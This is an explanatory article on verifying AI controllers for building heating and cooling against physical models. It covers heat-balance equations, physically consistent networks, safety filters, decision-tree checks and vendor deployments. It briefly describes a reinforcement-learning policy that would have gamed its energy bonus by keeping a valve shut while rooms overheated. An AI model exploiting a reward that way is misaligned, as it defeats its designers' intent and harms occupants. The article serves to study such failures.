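# Physics-informed verification of AI agents that control building operations: what checking against physical models can and cannot guarantee

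## How AI controls a building and what a check against physics means

In buildings, physics-informed verification means checking an AI controller against a physical model of the building it controls. The model is a set of equations or a simulator that predicts how the building will respond to commands, weather and use. The controllers run heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), deciding how warm a room should be, how far a valve opens and when a chiller starts. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong et al., 2026) reports that HVAC takes about 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, so owners have good reason to want better control. They also have occupants to consider, and equipment that a run of bad commands can wear out or break.

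### From the sensor to the valve

Large buildings had automatic controls long before they used AI. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, using a four-storey college building in Burnaby, Canada, as an example. The building has ten air-handling units, each made up of fans, filters, and heating and cooling coils. One unit supplies seven zones on the fourth floor: six classrooms and an office area. A zone is a room or group of rooms whose temperature one controller regulates as a whole.

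On a winter morning in a building like this, a classroom sensor reads 19 °C. The reading goes to the building management system, the computers and controllers that read the sensors and drive the equipment. A supervisory layer in that system holds the setpoint, or target value. One typical schedule sets it to 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and about 15.6 °C overnight. A local control loop compares the reading with the setpoint and opens the valve that lets hot water into the heating coil. This loop is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adjusts the valve based on the error's current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Warmer air then reaches the classroom, and some minutes later the sensor registers the change.

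According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a learning controller can join this chain by tuning the PID loop, replacing it, working with a predictive optimiser, or sitting above the loop and choosing setpoints and schedules. The choice affects what a check has to model. If the AI writes setpoints, the PID loop still controls the valve, so a check has to predict how both the loop and the room will behave. AI that drives the valve directly is simpler to model, but the equipment's only protection from its mistakes is whatever limits the engineers have added. In both cases, room temperature changes slowly enough that several minutes usually pass between commands, and a computer can do a lot of checking in that time.

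### Three kinds of AI controller

A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it commands. Training adjusts the rule, by trial and error or from recorded data, to collect as much as possible of a reward defined by its designers. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of this kind for hotels. Every five minutes, it reads 21 inputs for each cooling unit and sets the chilled-water valve between 0 and 100% open. The reward includes penalties for energy use and discomfort. The discomfort penalty is zero within half a degree of the target and reaches its maximum at 2 °C, so a room 6 °C off target gets the same penalty as one 2 °C off. A penalty like this discourages bad outcomes but doesn't rule them out. A reward can also encourage bad outcomes. Ali and colleagues set the bonus for low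 energy use to zero because the policy would have earned it by keeping the valve closed while the rooms overheated.

At each step, a model predictive control (MPC) system uses a model to simulate possible sequences of commands over the coming hours and picks the best one that keeps predicted temperatures within limits. It sends only the first command, then repeats the process with fresh readings. Engineers traditionally built and calibrated the model for each building, which is laborious. Newer versions learn the model from data. In August 2026, the HVAC manufacturer Trane Technologies announced one that uses a neural network with some physics built in and can cool a building before the hours when electricity is most expensive. The company reports energy savings of up to 19% in early tests but describes the work as exploratory, with field trials still to come. MPC already includes a kind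 of check, since it plans within the temperature limits. But the check relies on the same model as the planner, so if the model is wrong about the building, both the plan and the check will be wrong.

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that reads building data and issues commands through software tools. It can use information that a numerical controller can't, such as an occupant's written complaint or a maintenance manual. In the Office-in-the-Loop project, which Neubauer and colleagues discuss, a language model received heat maps of a real office, feedback from its occupants and sensor readings, and issued the HVAC setpoints. Another language-model system, for controlling chillers, took about two seconds per step, which is fast enough for deciding which chiller to run but too slow for the fastest control loops. A bigger difficulty for verification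 is that the same workflow can produce different recommendations on different runs. Engineers can analyse a small neural-network policy mathematically because it is a fixed function, but a language model with a set of tools is far too large and changeable for that, so verification relies more on checking its commands one at a time.

### Where a check can sit

An engineer can examine a policy before it controls the building, aiming for a proof that covers every situation within stated bounds. No number of test runs can supply such a proof. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) takes this approach by combining two quantities: how sharply the building's temperatures respond to a change, which the researchers estimated from data, and how sharply the policy's output responds to a change in its inputs.

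A component called a safety filter can also check each command before it reaches the equipment. It passes the command if a model predicts a safe result, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Many systems in real buildings use a cruder check, a fixed limit that doesn't rely on a model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test in an occupied house where a rule barred both controllers from any setpoint below 17 °C. The hotel system limits valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. That prevents sudden swings, but the valve can still close step by step and stay closed while the rooms heat up.

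Catching that kind of slow failure requires a prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, in which a learning agent recommended setpoints to the existing controllers. The system allowed an action only if the predicted value of each constrained quantity, plus a margin that grew with the prediction's uncertainty, stayed under its limit. When no action passed, control returned to the building's ordinary operating sequence, which served as the fallback controller, a simple and trusted controller that takes over when a check fails.

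The last place for a check is after the command, when the sensors show what the building did. The hotel system can take a unit back from the policy if the measurements show too many violations. Willow, a building-software company, says its platform tests after an action whether it achieved its goal, according to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026). Checking afterwards comes too late to prevent the first bad effect, but comparing the predicted response with the measured one tests whether the model matches the building. A proof about a policy or a filter on its commands does not test this, because it checks the AI against the model.

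### The form of a guarantee

Some vocabulary makes it possible to say exactly what these checks prove. The safe set is the collection of conditions that the building must never leave, for instance every zone between 20 and 24 °C. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose: weather, sunlight, the body heat of thirty students who have just walked into a classroom. Write x for the building's present condition, u for the command and w for the disturbance. The physical model is then a function f that gives the condition one step later:

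next x = f(x, u, w)

The policy, π, picks the command from the condition, so u = π(x). Call the safe set S. Let W be the range of disturbances that the engineer has decided to allow for, say outdoor temperatures down to −10 °C and no more than thirty people in the room. The safe set is forward invariant under the policy if

f(x, π(x), w) is in S, for every x in S and every w in W.

In words, from any safe condition, under any disturbance in the range, the next condition is also safe. If the building starts in S, it is still in S one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that. A calculation about a single five-minute step therefore covers the whole winter. A certificate is a computed proof that a policy has a property such as this one, given stated assumptions.

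The band from 20 to 24 °C will often fail the test. A room at 20.1 °C whose walls are still cold from the night may drop below 20 °C even with the heating at full power, and no policy can prevent that. Engineers then look for a smaller set of conditions inside the band that the equipment can maintain, and prove invariance for that set.

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional. The property is guaranteed only if the model, the measurements, the disturbance bounds and the actuators (the valves, dampers and motors that carry out commands) are as assumed. Ordinary events can break each of these conditions without causing an error in the mathematics. For example, a contractor moves a partition wall, and f no longer describes the room. Someone puts a printer under the temperature sensor, so the policy receives the wrong x. The temperature drops below −10 °C in a cold spell, which takes w outside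 W. A valve sticks, and the building doesn't receive the u assumed in the proof.

The 17 °C rule in the house is a small example. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* credits it with ensuring that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures, whatever the policy's output. But the rule directly controls only the software setpoint, so it guarantees a temperature only as long as the heating works and can keep up on the coldest night.

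### Comfort limits and dangerous limits

How much those conditions matter depends on what happens when the building crosses a limit. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, draw on two research projects on AI control of buildings. They worry mostly about energy wasted by heating and cooling at once, temperature swings that make occupants complain, and valves and motors that wear out early because the controller keeps changing its commands. They consider frozen pipes and equipment fires rare, for reasons that have little to do with AI: heavy walls and floors slow temperature changes, building codes require protective measures, and safety interlocks keep equipment out of dangerous states. They base this on HVAC and lighting, with a university building as one of their sites. Applying their conclusion to an operating theatre or a data centre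 would be a mistake, because a short loss of airflow or cooling there can do serious harm.

A comfort limit can therefore rest on statistics and a roughly correct model, but a dangerous limit needs protection that still works when the model is wrong. If a controller keeps an office between 20 and 24 °C for 99% of the year, the temperature is outside that range for about 88 hours. Tenants may complain, but most owners would accept it. If crossing the limit injures someone or destroys a chiller, a single hour may be too much. The hotel system can let its policy control a unit once the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it takes back control when the measured rate reaches 60%. Such thresholds may be tolerable for guest room comfort with operators watching, but they would be useless for anything more serious.

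### Where deployment stands

Research on language-model agents is limited. Neubauer and colleagues coded 66 peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026 and classed none as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research-only. A workflow counted as ready only if it had sustained or repeated use in real operation, under human oversight and without giving the model authority over safety-critical actions. Fifteen of the studies dealt mainly with control, and 12 of those ran only in simulation. Two of the three near-term papers report the same Office-in-the-Loop experiment, and the third is about processing building documents. The near-term evidence for a language model controlling a real building therefore comes from one office over about seven and a half weeks, with a reported energy saving of 47.9%.

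The review is limited because one person coded the studies and the most common models in them were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. Better models alone would not change its conclusion, since the studies mostly lack time in real buildings. Reinforcement learning has a longer record, including the 2022 cooling experiments, but it has also been hard to move from the laboratory into real buildings. The hotel policy runs on 104 units in shadow mode, which means the system logs its advice but never carries it out. Ali and colleagues report that they have no measured comfort or energy results for it yet.

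Companies are already selling these products. The review excluded vendor demonstrations and preprints, and its search closed months before the launches of autumn 2026, so it can neither confirm nor refute the vendors' claims. Willow said in September that its new agents were live across the building portfolios of Fortune 100 companies in 47 countries. Its Control Agents can recommend adjustments to equipment or make them directly, as each customer chooses, within limits the customer sets. Climate Control News reports a saving of nearly $4 million in a year at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, but this came from resolving problems, deferring replacements and reducing unplanned maintenance, which are different from autonomous control. Trane launched a product the same month that "helps adjust" the setpoints of chiller plants, according to Trane Technologies' *Trane® Introduces New AI and Digital Solutions*.

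Honeywell Technologies followed in October with Forge Cognition, which adds AI agents and simulations of the building to its existing control systems. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and the company is piloting it at a Dubai hotel, a Singapore shopping mall and several campuses (Climate Control News, *AI platform for facility operations*, 2026). Operators can test a change in the simulation before they make it. The value of this physical check depends on how closely the simulation matches the building. The autonomous mode is not in use, and Suresh Venkatarayalu, Honeywell's chief technology officer, expects people to stay in the loop for "probably next two to three years" (Lichtenberg, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, 2026). At Nvidia's headquarters, the main pilot site, Honeywell says it has identified energy savings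 of close to 10%, which it has not yet achieved. In November the company released more products to speed the move "from automation to autonomy" (Climate Control News, *AI-powered building operations*, 2026).

Venkatarayalu told a conference in October that the operators stay because his customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while the best general AI models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*). These figures are rough and not tied to a particular task. If they applied to a controller that issues a command every five minutes, or 288 a day, 85% accuracy would mean about 43 wrong commands a day, and 99.9999% would mean about one every nine and a half years.

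## The physical models that checks rely on

For room temperature, the function f in the invariance condition is usually based on conservation of energy, which means that a room warms up when more heat enters than leaves.

### The heat balance of one room

Treat the room and its contents as a single lump with one temperature, T. Its heat capacity, C, is the energy that warms it by one degree, in kilowatt-hours per kelvin (kWh/K). A difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius. The heater delivers a power u, in kilowatts. Heat escapes through walls, windows and gaps in proportion to the difference between T and the outdoor temperature, T_out. The constant of proportionality is UA, in kW/K, where U stands for how easily heat passes through a square metre of wall and A for the area. Everything else goes into d, which is positive when it adds heat (sunlight, people,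 computers) and negative when it removes heat (a draught, a window someone has left open). Energy in minus energy out then gives the rate of warming:

C dT/dt = u − UA(T − T_out) + d

A computer that checks commands works in steps of fixed length dt. If the right-hand side stays roughly constant during a step, the change in temperature is the rate multiplied by dt:

T(next) = T + (dt/C)(u − UA(T − T_out) + d)

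This is f for one room, where the condition x is T, the command is u, and the disturbance w is the pair (T_out, d). *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2021) derives a fuller version with the same structure and separate terms for sunlight, occupants and the room next door.

### The example room

To show what a check does, this example uses a room with C = 2 kWh/K and UA = 0.1 kW/K. The controller issues a command every 15 minutes (dt = 0.25 hours). The heater can supply 0 to 3 kW, and the room has no cooling. Nobody measures d, but the engineer assumes that it stays between −0.5 and +0.5 kW. The safe set is 20 to 24 °C.

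The factor dt/C is 0.25/2 = 0.125, so each kilowatt changes the temperature by 0.125 K per step. Suppose the room is at 21 °C and the outside air is at 0 °C. The room loses 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 kW. With the heater at full power and d at zero, the surplus is 0.9 kW and the next temperature is 21.11 °C. The unmeasured d can move that result by up to 0.0625 K either way. This is a small change, but the ±0.5 kW range assumed for d is also small. A seated adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so 0.5 kW covers about five people. Thirty students would add about 3 kW, as much as the heater at full power, and no proof based on the ±0.5 kW range would apply while they were in the room.

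The equation also shows what the equipment can't do. Put the room at exactly 20 °C. It stays there or warms up only if the heat coming in at least matches the heat going out:

u + d ≥ 0.1 × (20 − T_out)

A controller can set u to at most 3 kW, and the worst d is −0.5 kW, which leaves 2.5 kW. That covers the loss only if T_out is −5 °C or higher. Below that, the heater is too small for any controller to guarantee 20 °C, and starting with a warmer room only delays the drop. At −10 °C outside, with full power and the worst d, the room drifts towards 15 °C. If it starts at 24 °C, it drops below 20 °C after 47 steps (11.75 hours), which is shorter than a long winter night.

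An engineer who wants a guarantee down to −10 °C therefore has to install a 3.5 kW heater, shrink d, or accept a lower limit. Training the AI more would not help. At the top of the band, with the heater off and d at +0.5 kW, a room at 24 °C keeps warming whenever the outdoor temperature is above 19 °C. So a proof for this room can cover outdoor temperatures from −5 to 19 °C at most.

### What each family of model assumes

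The model of the example room is the simplest resistance-capacitance (RC) model. The name comes from electrical circuits, because a wall resists the flow of heat as a resistor resists current, and a heavy floor stores heat as a capacitor stores charge. The resistance R is 1/UA, here 10 K per kilowatt. Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026) tested the two most common versions in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*. The first has three numbers to estimate: a resistance, a capacitance and a term for sunlight. The second gives the walls and roof their own temperature, which adds another resistance and capacitance, for a total of five numbers.

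Without a separate temperature for the walls, a model can't distinguish a room with cold walls from one with warm walls. But sensors rarely measure the temperature inside a wall. Raisch and colleagues set the starting wall temperature by assuming that heat is flowing steadily from the room to the outside, which is least accurate just after the heating comes on.

An RC model needs only a few weeks of data. With the best of the estimation methods that Raisch and colleagues compared, the two-capacitance model predicted the next 24 hours in eight simulated houses with an average error of 0.92 K after 12 days of data and about 0.65 K after 72 days. In three real buildings, the error after 12 days was 0.47 K. The data must also be suitable, but few buildings measure the heat that reaches a room, and a building in normal use keeps its temperature nearly constant, which reveals little about how it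 responds to heating. Engineers can learn more by switching the heating on and off at random, though this causes occupants some discomfort. The search for parameter values can also settle on a poor set that no small change improves. The usual fitting method, a genetic algorithm, took more than five hours per run, and *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications* (2025) likewise lists poor scaling with growing data as a key weakness of RC estimation.

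Detailed simulators work from the building's design. They calculate the heat passing through each wall, window and floor, and they separate effects that the one-room equation combines in d. EnergyPlus, one of the best known, divides the heat from people, lights and equipment into three parts. Convective heat warms the air immediately, radiant heat warms the surfaces first and reaches the air later, and latent heat is added as moisture that the ventilation has to handle. These simulators can predict conditions that the building has never experienced, but they need its geometry, materials, equipment performance and occupancy schedules, and then repeated calibration for each building, according to Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation*. They also simplify. ApacheSim treats the air in a room as perfectly mixed, with one temperature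 throughout, unless the modeller divides the room up or adds a separate airflow calculation (IES's *Room & Building Heat Balance* describes this as a "stirred tank"). Such a model can't show that a desk beside a sunny window is hotter than the rest of the room.

A plain neural network has almost no physics built in. It learns from records how temperature follows from weather, heating and time of day, so its quality depends on the range of situations they cover. Raisch and colleagues found that a low prediction error does not guarantee good control. In their simulated houses, the plain network had by far the lowest prediction error, 0.32 K after 12 days of data. They also used each model in a model predictive controller and totalled penalties for discomfort, energy use and abrupt changes in heating. The best RC model averaged 177, an ordinary controller without a model averaged 265, and the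 plain network averaged 5,503.

Raisch and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation. A planner searches through many possible commands, including ones that the building's old controller never issued, and the network's predictions for those can be badly wrong. The search method may also explain some of the gap, because the planner could find the best plan exactly with an RC model but had to use a less reliable search with the network. Plain networks don't always fail in control. In an earlier comparison that they cite, in a simulated office, a neural network saved slightly more energy than an RC model (8.4% against 7.2%). But a low prediction error on ordinary data isn't enough to tell whether a network will fail in control. Safety checks have the same problem as planners, because they are most needed for unusual commands.

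The remaining family adds physics to the network. Jiang and colleagues sort the methods by whether the physics enters through the data, the training objective, the network's structure, or hard constraints on the network. For verification, the difference between a penalty and a constraint matters most. A penalty in the training objective worsens the network's score for unphysical predictions, so training tends to steer the network away from them, whereas a constraint makes a particular kind of unphysical prediction impossible.

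### Networks that can't get the sign wrong

Di Natale and colleagues (2021) showed why a constraint might be necessary. They trained a standard long short-term memory network (LSTM) on data from an apartment. It fitted the training data better than the alternatives, but it sometimes predicted that the room would be warmer with the cooling on than with the heating on. A safety filter built on such a model could therefore turn on the cooling when the room is too cold.

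They call a model physically consistent if its predictions move the right way when certain inputs change. Let P_j be the heating power at step j, with cooling counted as negative, and let T_k be the predicted temperature at a later step k. The first condition is

∂T_k/∂P_j > 0 for every j < k

Increasing the heating at any earlier moment must never make the model predict a colder room. The same condition applies to increases in the outdoor temperature and the temperature next door.

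Their physically consistent neural network meets these conditions by splitting the prediction in two, T = D + E. A neural network computes D from the sunlight, the time of day and the calendar. It never receives the heating power, the outdoor temperature or the temperature next door. Those go only into E, a simple running account of energy:

E(next) = E + a·u − b(T − T_out) − c(T − T_next door)

Here a, b and c are numbers that training adjusts together with the network. Adding the two parts and following the effect of a command forward gives the derivative exactly. One extra unit of heating changes the temperature j steps later by

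a(1 − b − c)^(j−1)

This is positive for every j as long as a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. The neural network doesn't appear in the expression, so nothing it has learned can reverse the effect of heating, and the proof also holds for situations outside the training data. The example room has the same form, with a = 0.125, b = 0.0125 and c = 0. An extra kilowatt during one step makes the room 0.125 K warmer at the end of that step and still 0.114 K warmer two hours after the step began.

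The guarantee covers only the inputs in E. Sunlight is an input to the neural network instead, so the model could in principle predict that more sun cools the room. If the controller sets a valve opening rather than the heating power, the model also needs a rule for converting the opening into power, and that rule must always give more heat for a wider opening.

Di Natale and colleagues tested the network on one bedroom in Dübendorf, Switzerland, using three years of data and almost 2,000 three-day predictions. After 72 hours its average error was 0.88 °C, about 40% lower than the 1.48 °C of an RC model. This was an important result in 2021 because it showed that a network could obey some physics without losing accuracy. However, the RC model was a simple one, and it was more accurate one hour ahead, with an error of 0.19 °C against the network's 0.31 °C. This was partly because the network's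 warm-up procedure could start a prediction from slightly the wrong temperature. The RC model would therefore have been the better choice for a filter that looks only an hour ahead.

### Why the right sign isn't enough

A derivative can be positive but far too small or too large. Suppose a model of the example room is correct except that it doubles the heater's effect to 0.25 K per kilowatt per step. The model still predicts that more heating makes the room warmer, so it passes every test of sign. If the room is at 20.1 °C, the outside temperature is 0 °C, d is zero and the AI commands 1 kW, the model predicts that the room will stay at 20.1 °C, and the filter allows the command. The real room drops to 19.97 °C and leaves the safe set in one step.

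Common tests miss this kind of error. Jiang and colleagues describe a sanity check that sets the model's heating or cooling to its maximum or minimum and adds up how far the predicted temperatures move in the wrong direction. A model that predicts a fall of 1 K in 15 minutes and one that predicts the same fall in an hour can both get a perfect score of zero. They also suggest comparing the distribution of the model's responses with measured ones. That test is better, but it still measures only similarity, and an invariance proof needs an upper limit on the error.

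The opposite error, an effect that is too small, appeared in real data. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues extended their method to the whole three-room apartment and compared it with other models, including a plain LSTM and a second network trained with a penalty for wrong signs. Each of these two networks predicted almost the same temperatures whether one room was heated, cooled or left alone. The penalty had pushed the effect of heating towards zero without reducing how often it had the wrong sign. Both networks still fitted the data well, with average errors of 1.27 and 1.37 °C over three days, close to the 1.17 to 1.25 °C of the physically consistent versions.

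Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the records. The apartment has a wall of east-facing windows, and every controller used during those years had reacted to the weather in much the same way. A network could therefore predict the temperature from the weather alone, without learning the separate effect of the heating. Such a network has learned the combined behaviour of the building and its old controller, so it can't show what a new controller's command would do, which is what a safety filter needs to know. A simple linear model in the same study also failed to capture the full effect of heating. Its construction guaranteed the right signs but could not supply information that the data lacked.

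### Four models in six classrooms

The apartment tests used records from the same years for training and evaluation. Zhan, Botterud and colleagues, in *Dealing with Corner Cases in Occupant-Centric Control* (2025), studied what happens when a building's operation changes, using data from six adjoining university classrooms over two winters. In the first winter, the heating followed a fixed daily schedule. In the second, it followed the class timetable, so each room had a different pattern every weekday and was often cooler.

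They compared four models with increasing amounts of physics: an LSTM, an LSTM with a penalty for wrong signs, a network with a physically consistent structure, and an RC model. The consistent network had a different design from the one in the Swiss apartment. It blocked connections that would let an input affect the past, and it kept its weights non-negative. The three networks trained on data from December 2023 and January 2024, while the RC model used shorter stretches of data from the same period. Each model predicted 24 hours at a time, first for February 2024 and then for a month of the second winter. The researchers gave the models the true weather, carbon dioxide levels (a sign of how many people were present) and heating for each day, so the errors came from the models rather than from forecasts of those inputs.

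| Model | Average error, first winter (°C) | Average error, second winter (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| LSTM with penalty | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Physically consistent network | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| RC model | 1.39 | 1.78 |

The three networks performed about equally well on the first winter's data, but not on the second's. The main reason was that new schedules had broken patterns that the networks relied on. The cooler rooms mattered less, since every prediction began from a measured temperature and stayed in a plausible range. In the first winter, all the rooms had warmed up together, and the two LSTMs had learned to treat heating in one room as a sign of warmth in another. On a November morning, they predicted that room 6 would start warming at 7 am, when the radiators came on in rooms 1 and 2, although its own radiator didn't start until 9. When Zhan and colleagues switched off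 the other two radiators in the input data, the false warming disappeared. In another room, the LSTMs predicted a rise in temperature just after the radiator had gone off for the night, as if it had been cooling the room.

The study also includes a corner case, a situation that training data seldom cover. On 6 February 2024, more than 90 people came into room 6, which normally held fewer than 50. The temperature rose above the cooling setpoint even though the cooling was running and it was about 0 °C outside. A controller that had predicted this could have lowered the heating beforehand and started supplying cool air earlier.

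None of the models came close to the real peak when predicting 24 hours ahead, and only the consistent network showed a rise in response to the crowd. All four did better overall when predicting three hours ahead, which the researchers judged to be about the time needed to prevent overheating. But just before the temperature rose sharply, only the consistent network predicted the rise. The LSTM, the LSTM with a penalty and the RC model all predicted a fall, so a controller relying on any of them would have waited.

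The RC model contains the most physics of the four, so its failure is the most instructive for verification. With a single capacitance per room, it couldn't separate a room's fast and slow exchanges of heat. The fitting procedure minimised long-term error by understating the effect of disturbances, which produced smooth curves that barely reacted to people or heating. The model was the most reliable on quiet nights but the least responsive during the day. The penalised LSTM had the opposite weakness, because it was so flexible that fitting the data outweighed the penalty.

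Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough constraints to keep its responses physical and enough freedom to fit complicated behaviour that it can react to what is happening in the room. They don't offer a method for finding the balance. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that constrains only the response to the control inputs, since constraining more of the network can reduce accuracy. This constrains the prediction a filter uses to compare two commands, but it leaves the response to a crowd unconstrained, and the crowd caused the trouble in room 6.

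The classroom evidence is narrow because it comes from one building and the corner case is a single day. The RC model was also basic. It had already worked in control experiments in the same rooms, so an average error of 1.4 °C over 24 hours doesn't make a model useless to a controller that gets a new reading every few minutes. The study compared only predictions, and nobody has tested whether the consistent network would have kept room 6 from overheating.

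## Checking a trained controller before it is used

An engineer with a model of a building can check a policy against it before the policy controls anything. The calculation can take hours because the policy is not yet running, and a successful proof covers every situation within its stated bounds. HVAC researchers have published two ways to do this. One turns the policy into a decision tree and inspects every branch. The other simulates a year of the policy's operation, then uses limits on how sharply the building can respond to cover situations that the simulation missed. The mathematics behind both methods supports weaker claims than the "guarantees" the researchers describe.

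### From a random planner to a decision tree

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, began with a controller that plans using a learned model of the building. Every 15 minutes it tries 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, predicts the result of each one 20 steps ahead, and applies the first setpoint of the best sequence. Because the search is random, the same situation can produce different commands, so a verifier has no fixed rule to check. The researchers simulated one day ten times with identical weather. At a single moment, the heating setpoint ranged from 15 to 22 °C, and each extreme had a probability above 10%.

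To get a fixed rule, they ran the planner repeatedly on each situation and recorded the setpoint it returned most often. A situation consists of six numbers: zone temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people in the zone. A standard algorithm then fitted a decision tree to the table of situations and setpoints. Each branching point compares one of the six numbers with a threshold, and each path ends at a leaf that holds a setpoint. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) had already used trees this way for a toy version of the video game Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart.

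Running the planner on every possible situation would have taken too long. Even 20 values for each of the five continuous variables give 3.2 million combinations, and the planner would need 444 hours at half a second each. An and colleagues instead took situations from historical records and added a little random noise to each. About 100 samples, or 28 minutes of computing, were enough for the tree to reach its best performance in simulation. The tree gives a setpoint for every possible input, but in weather unlike the records that setpoint is an extrapolation.

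### What the leaf check proves

The finished tree must meet three criteria. When the zone is warmer than the comfort range (20 to 23.5 °C in winter), the setpoint must be below the zone's temperature. When the zone is colder than the range, the setpoint must be above the zone's temperature. When the zone is within the range, the probability that it stays there must exceed a threshold that the building manager chooses.

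A program can check the rules about direction exactly, because the path to a leaf determines which situations the leaf handles. Suppose the path requires a zone temperature of at most 19 °C and an outdoor temperature of at most 5 °C. The leaf then handles every situation within those limits, whatever the wind, sunlight or number of people. There are infinitely many such situations, but the program can check them all with one comparison per leaf. A heating setpoint of 21 °C passes because it is above every zone temperature the leaf handles, while 16 °C fails because a room at 18 °C would get no heat. The algorithm replaces a failed setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, which is 21.75 °C in winter.

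An and colleagues tested the method on a simulated five-zone building in January. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves and needed no corrections. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, and 88 of them had setpoints that were too low for a cold room. These faults are the best argument for the method, because an ordinary month-long simulation might never reach some of those leaves, and their faults would then have gone into the building.

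The algorithm as printed examines a leaf only if its whole box lies outside the comfort range. It therefore misses a leaf that handles zone temperatures from 19 to 21 °C, which straddles the 20 °C limit, even though a setpoint of 18 °C would be wrong for the colder rooms. An easy fix is to split the leaf at 20 °C and check the cold half. Unless the researchers' code already does something like this, the number of corrections in the two cities is a minimum.

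With that repair, the claim of a "100% guarantee on the policy behavior" is correct, but the guarantee covers only whether the setpoint is above or below the measured temperature. Suppose the example room is at 19.5 °C on a −10 °C night. The tree sets the setpoint to 21.75 °C, and the local control loop turns the heater up to its full 3 kW. The room loses 2.95 kW to the outside and another 0.5 kW to a draught, so it cools to 19.44 °C in 15 minutes even though the policy passed the check. The leaf check uses no model of the building, so model errors can't undermine it, but it also can't predict temperatures.

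Engineers can check small neural networks in a similar way without converting them to trees. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes a neural thermostat with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, designed to keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. If the heater is on and the room is between 22 and 23 °C, the network should always switch the heater off. An exact calculation of its possible outputs showed that it sometimes leaves the heater on. The method can also find all the inputs that cause the fault, which is more useful to an engineer than a single bad example.

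### One step or many

Only one of An and colleagues' criteria concerns the room's future temperature. It applies when a zone is already inside the comfort range, and they could only estimate the probability that the zone would stay there. They drew situations from the noisy historical data, applied the tree's setpoint and used the learned model to predict the zone temperature one step later. The estimated probability was 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. The planner behind the tree had relied on the same kind of learned model, so if the model overstates the effect of heating, that error can lead the tree to choose a bad setpoint and also cause the check to miss it. The estimates also apply to weather and building use like those in the records, and they have no confidence interval.

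Statistics can at least make such a result precise. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains guarantees that combine a limit on the share of situations that may still fail with the chance that an unlucky sample missed a larger share. If a fixed policy failed in 1% or more of situations, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,375 independent samples would be at most about one in a million. More samples can lower the 1% limit, but no finite number can reduce it to zero.

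A bigger difficulty is that the criterion covers many future steps, while the check predicts only one. An and colleagues offer a proof that the two are equivalent. Any run that leaves the comfort range has a last moment inside it, and the situation at that moment fails a one-step check. Checking one step from every situation should therefore find every way a run can leave the range.

This reasoning is sound, and proves forward invariance, if the check covers every situation and finds no failures. For example, suppose a tree with two leaves controls the example room, supplying 3 kW of heating below 22 °C and none at 22 °C or above. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C, and the unmeasured heat d can take any value within ±0.5 kW. A room between 20 and 22 °C has the heating on, and its next temperature is between 20.06 and 22.16 °C. A room between 22 and 24 °C has the heating off, and its next temperature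 is between 21.66 and 23.76 °C. Both ranges lie inside the safe set, so a room that starts there stays there for as long as these conditions hold.

The equivalence no longer holds once some situations fail, because a one-step check counts only those that fail within one step. On a long −10 °C night with full power and the worst d, the example room drops below 20 °C whatever its starting temperature. But the room cools by only about 0.06 °C per step near the lower limit, so only rooms that start below 20.06 °C fail a one-step check. With starting temperatures spread evenly from 20 to 24 °C, the check gives a safe probability of 98.4%, while the true probability of staying safe all night is zero.

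The 95% for the published trees is similarly hard to interpret. If every step carried an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of getting through 20 steps, or five hours, without one would be 0.95^20, about 36%. This figure is only an illustration, because successive steps in a building are far from independent. The chance could be close to 95% if all the failures fell in the same few runs, or close to zero if each run had one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues argue that a learned controller's violations need to be reported in the same terms as the guarantee, and by that standard a claim about five hours needs a test of five-hour runs.

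A true many-step proof is possible for trees. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states. It cuts the box wherever it crosses a leaf boundary, so that each piece has a single command, and calculates for each piece a new box that is certain to contain every state reachable from that piece in one step. It then repeats the process with the new boxes. If no box touches the unsafe region in 200 steps, the policy is safe for 200 steps. A failed check can be a false alarm, because the boxes are somewhat larger than the sets of states they enclose.

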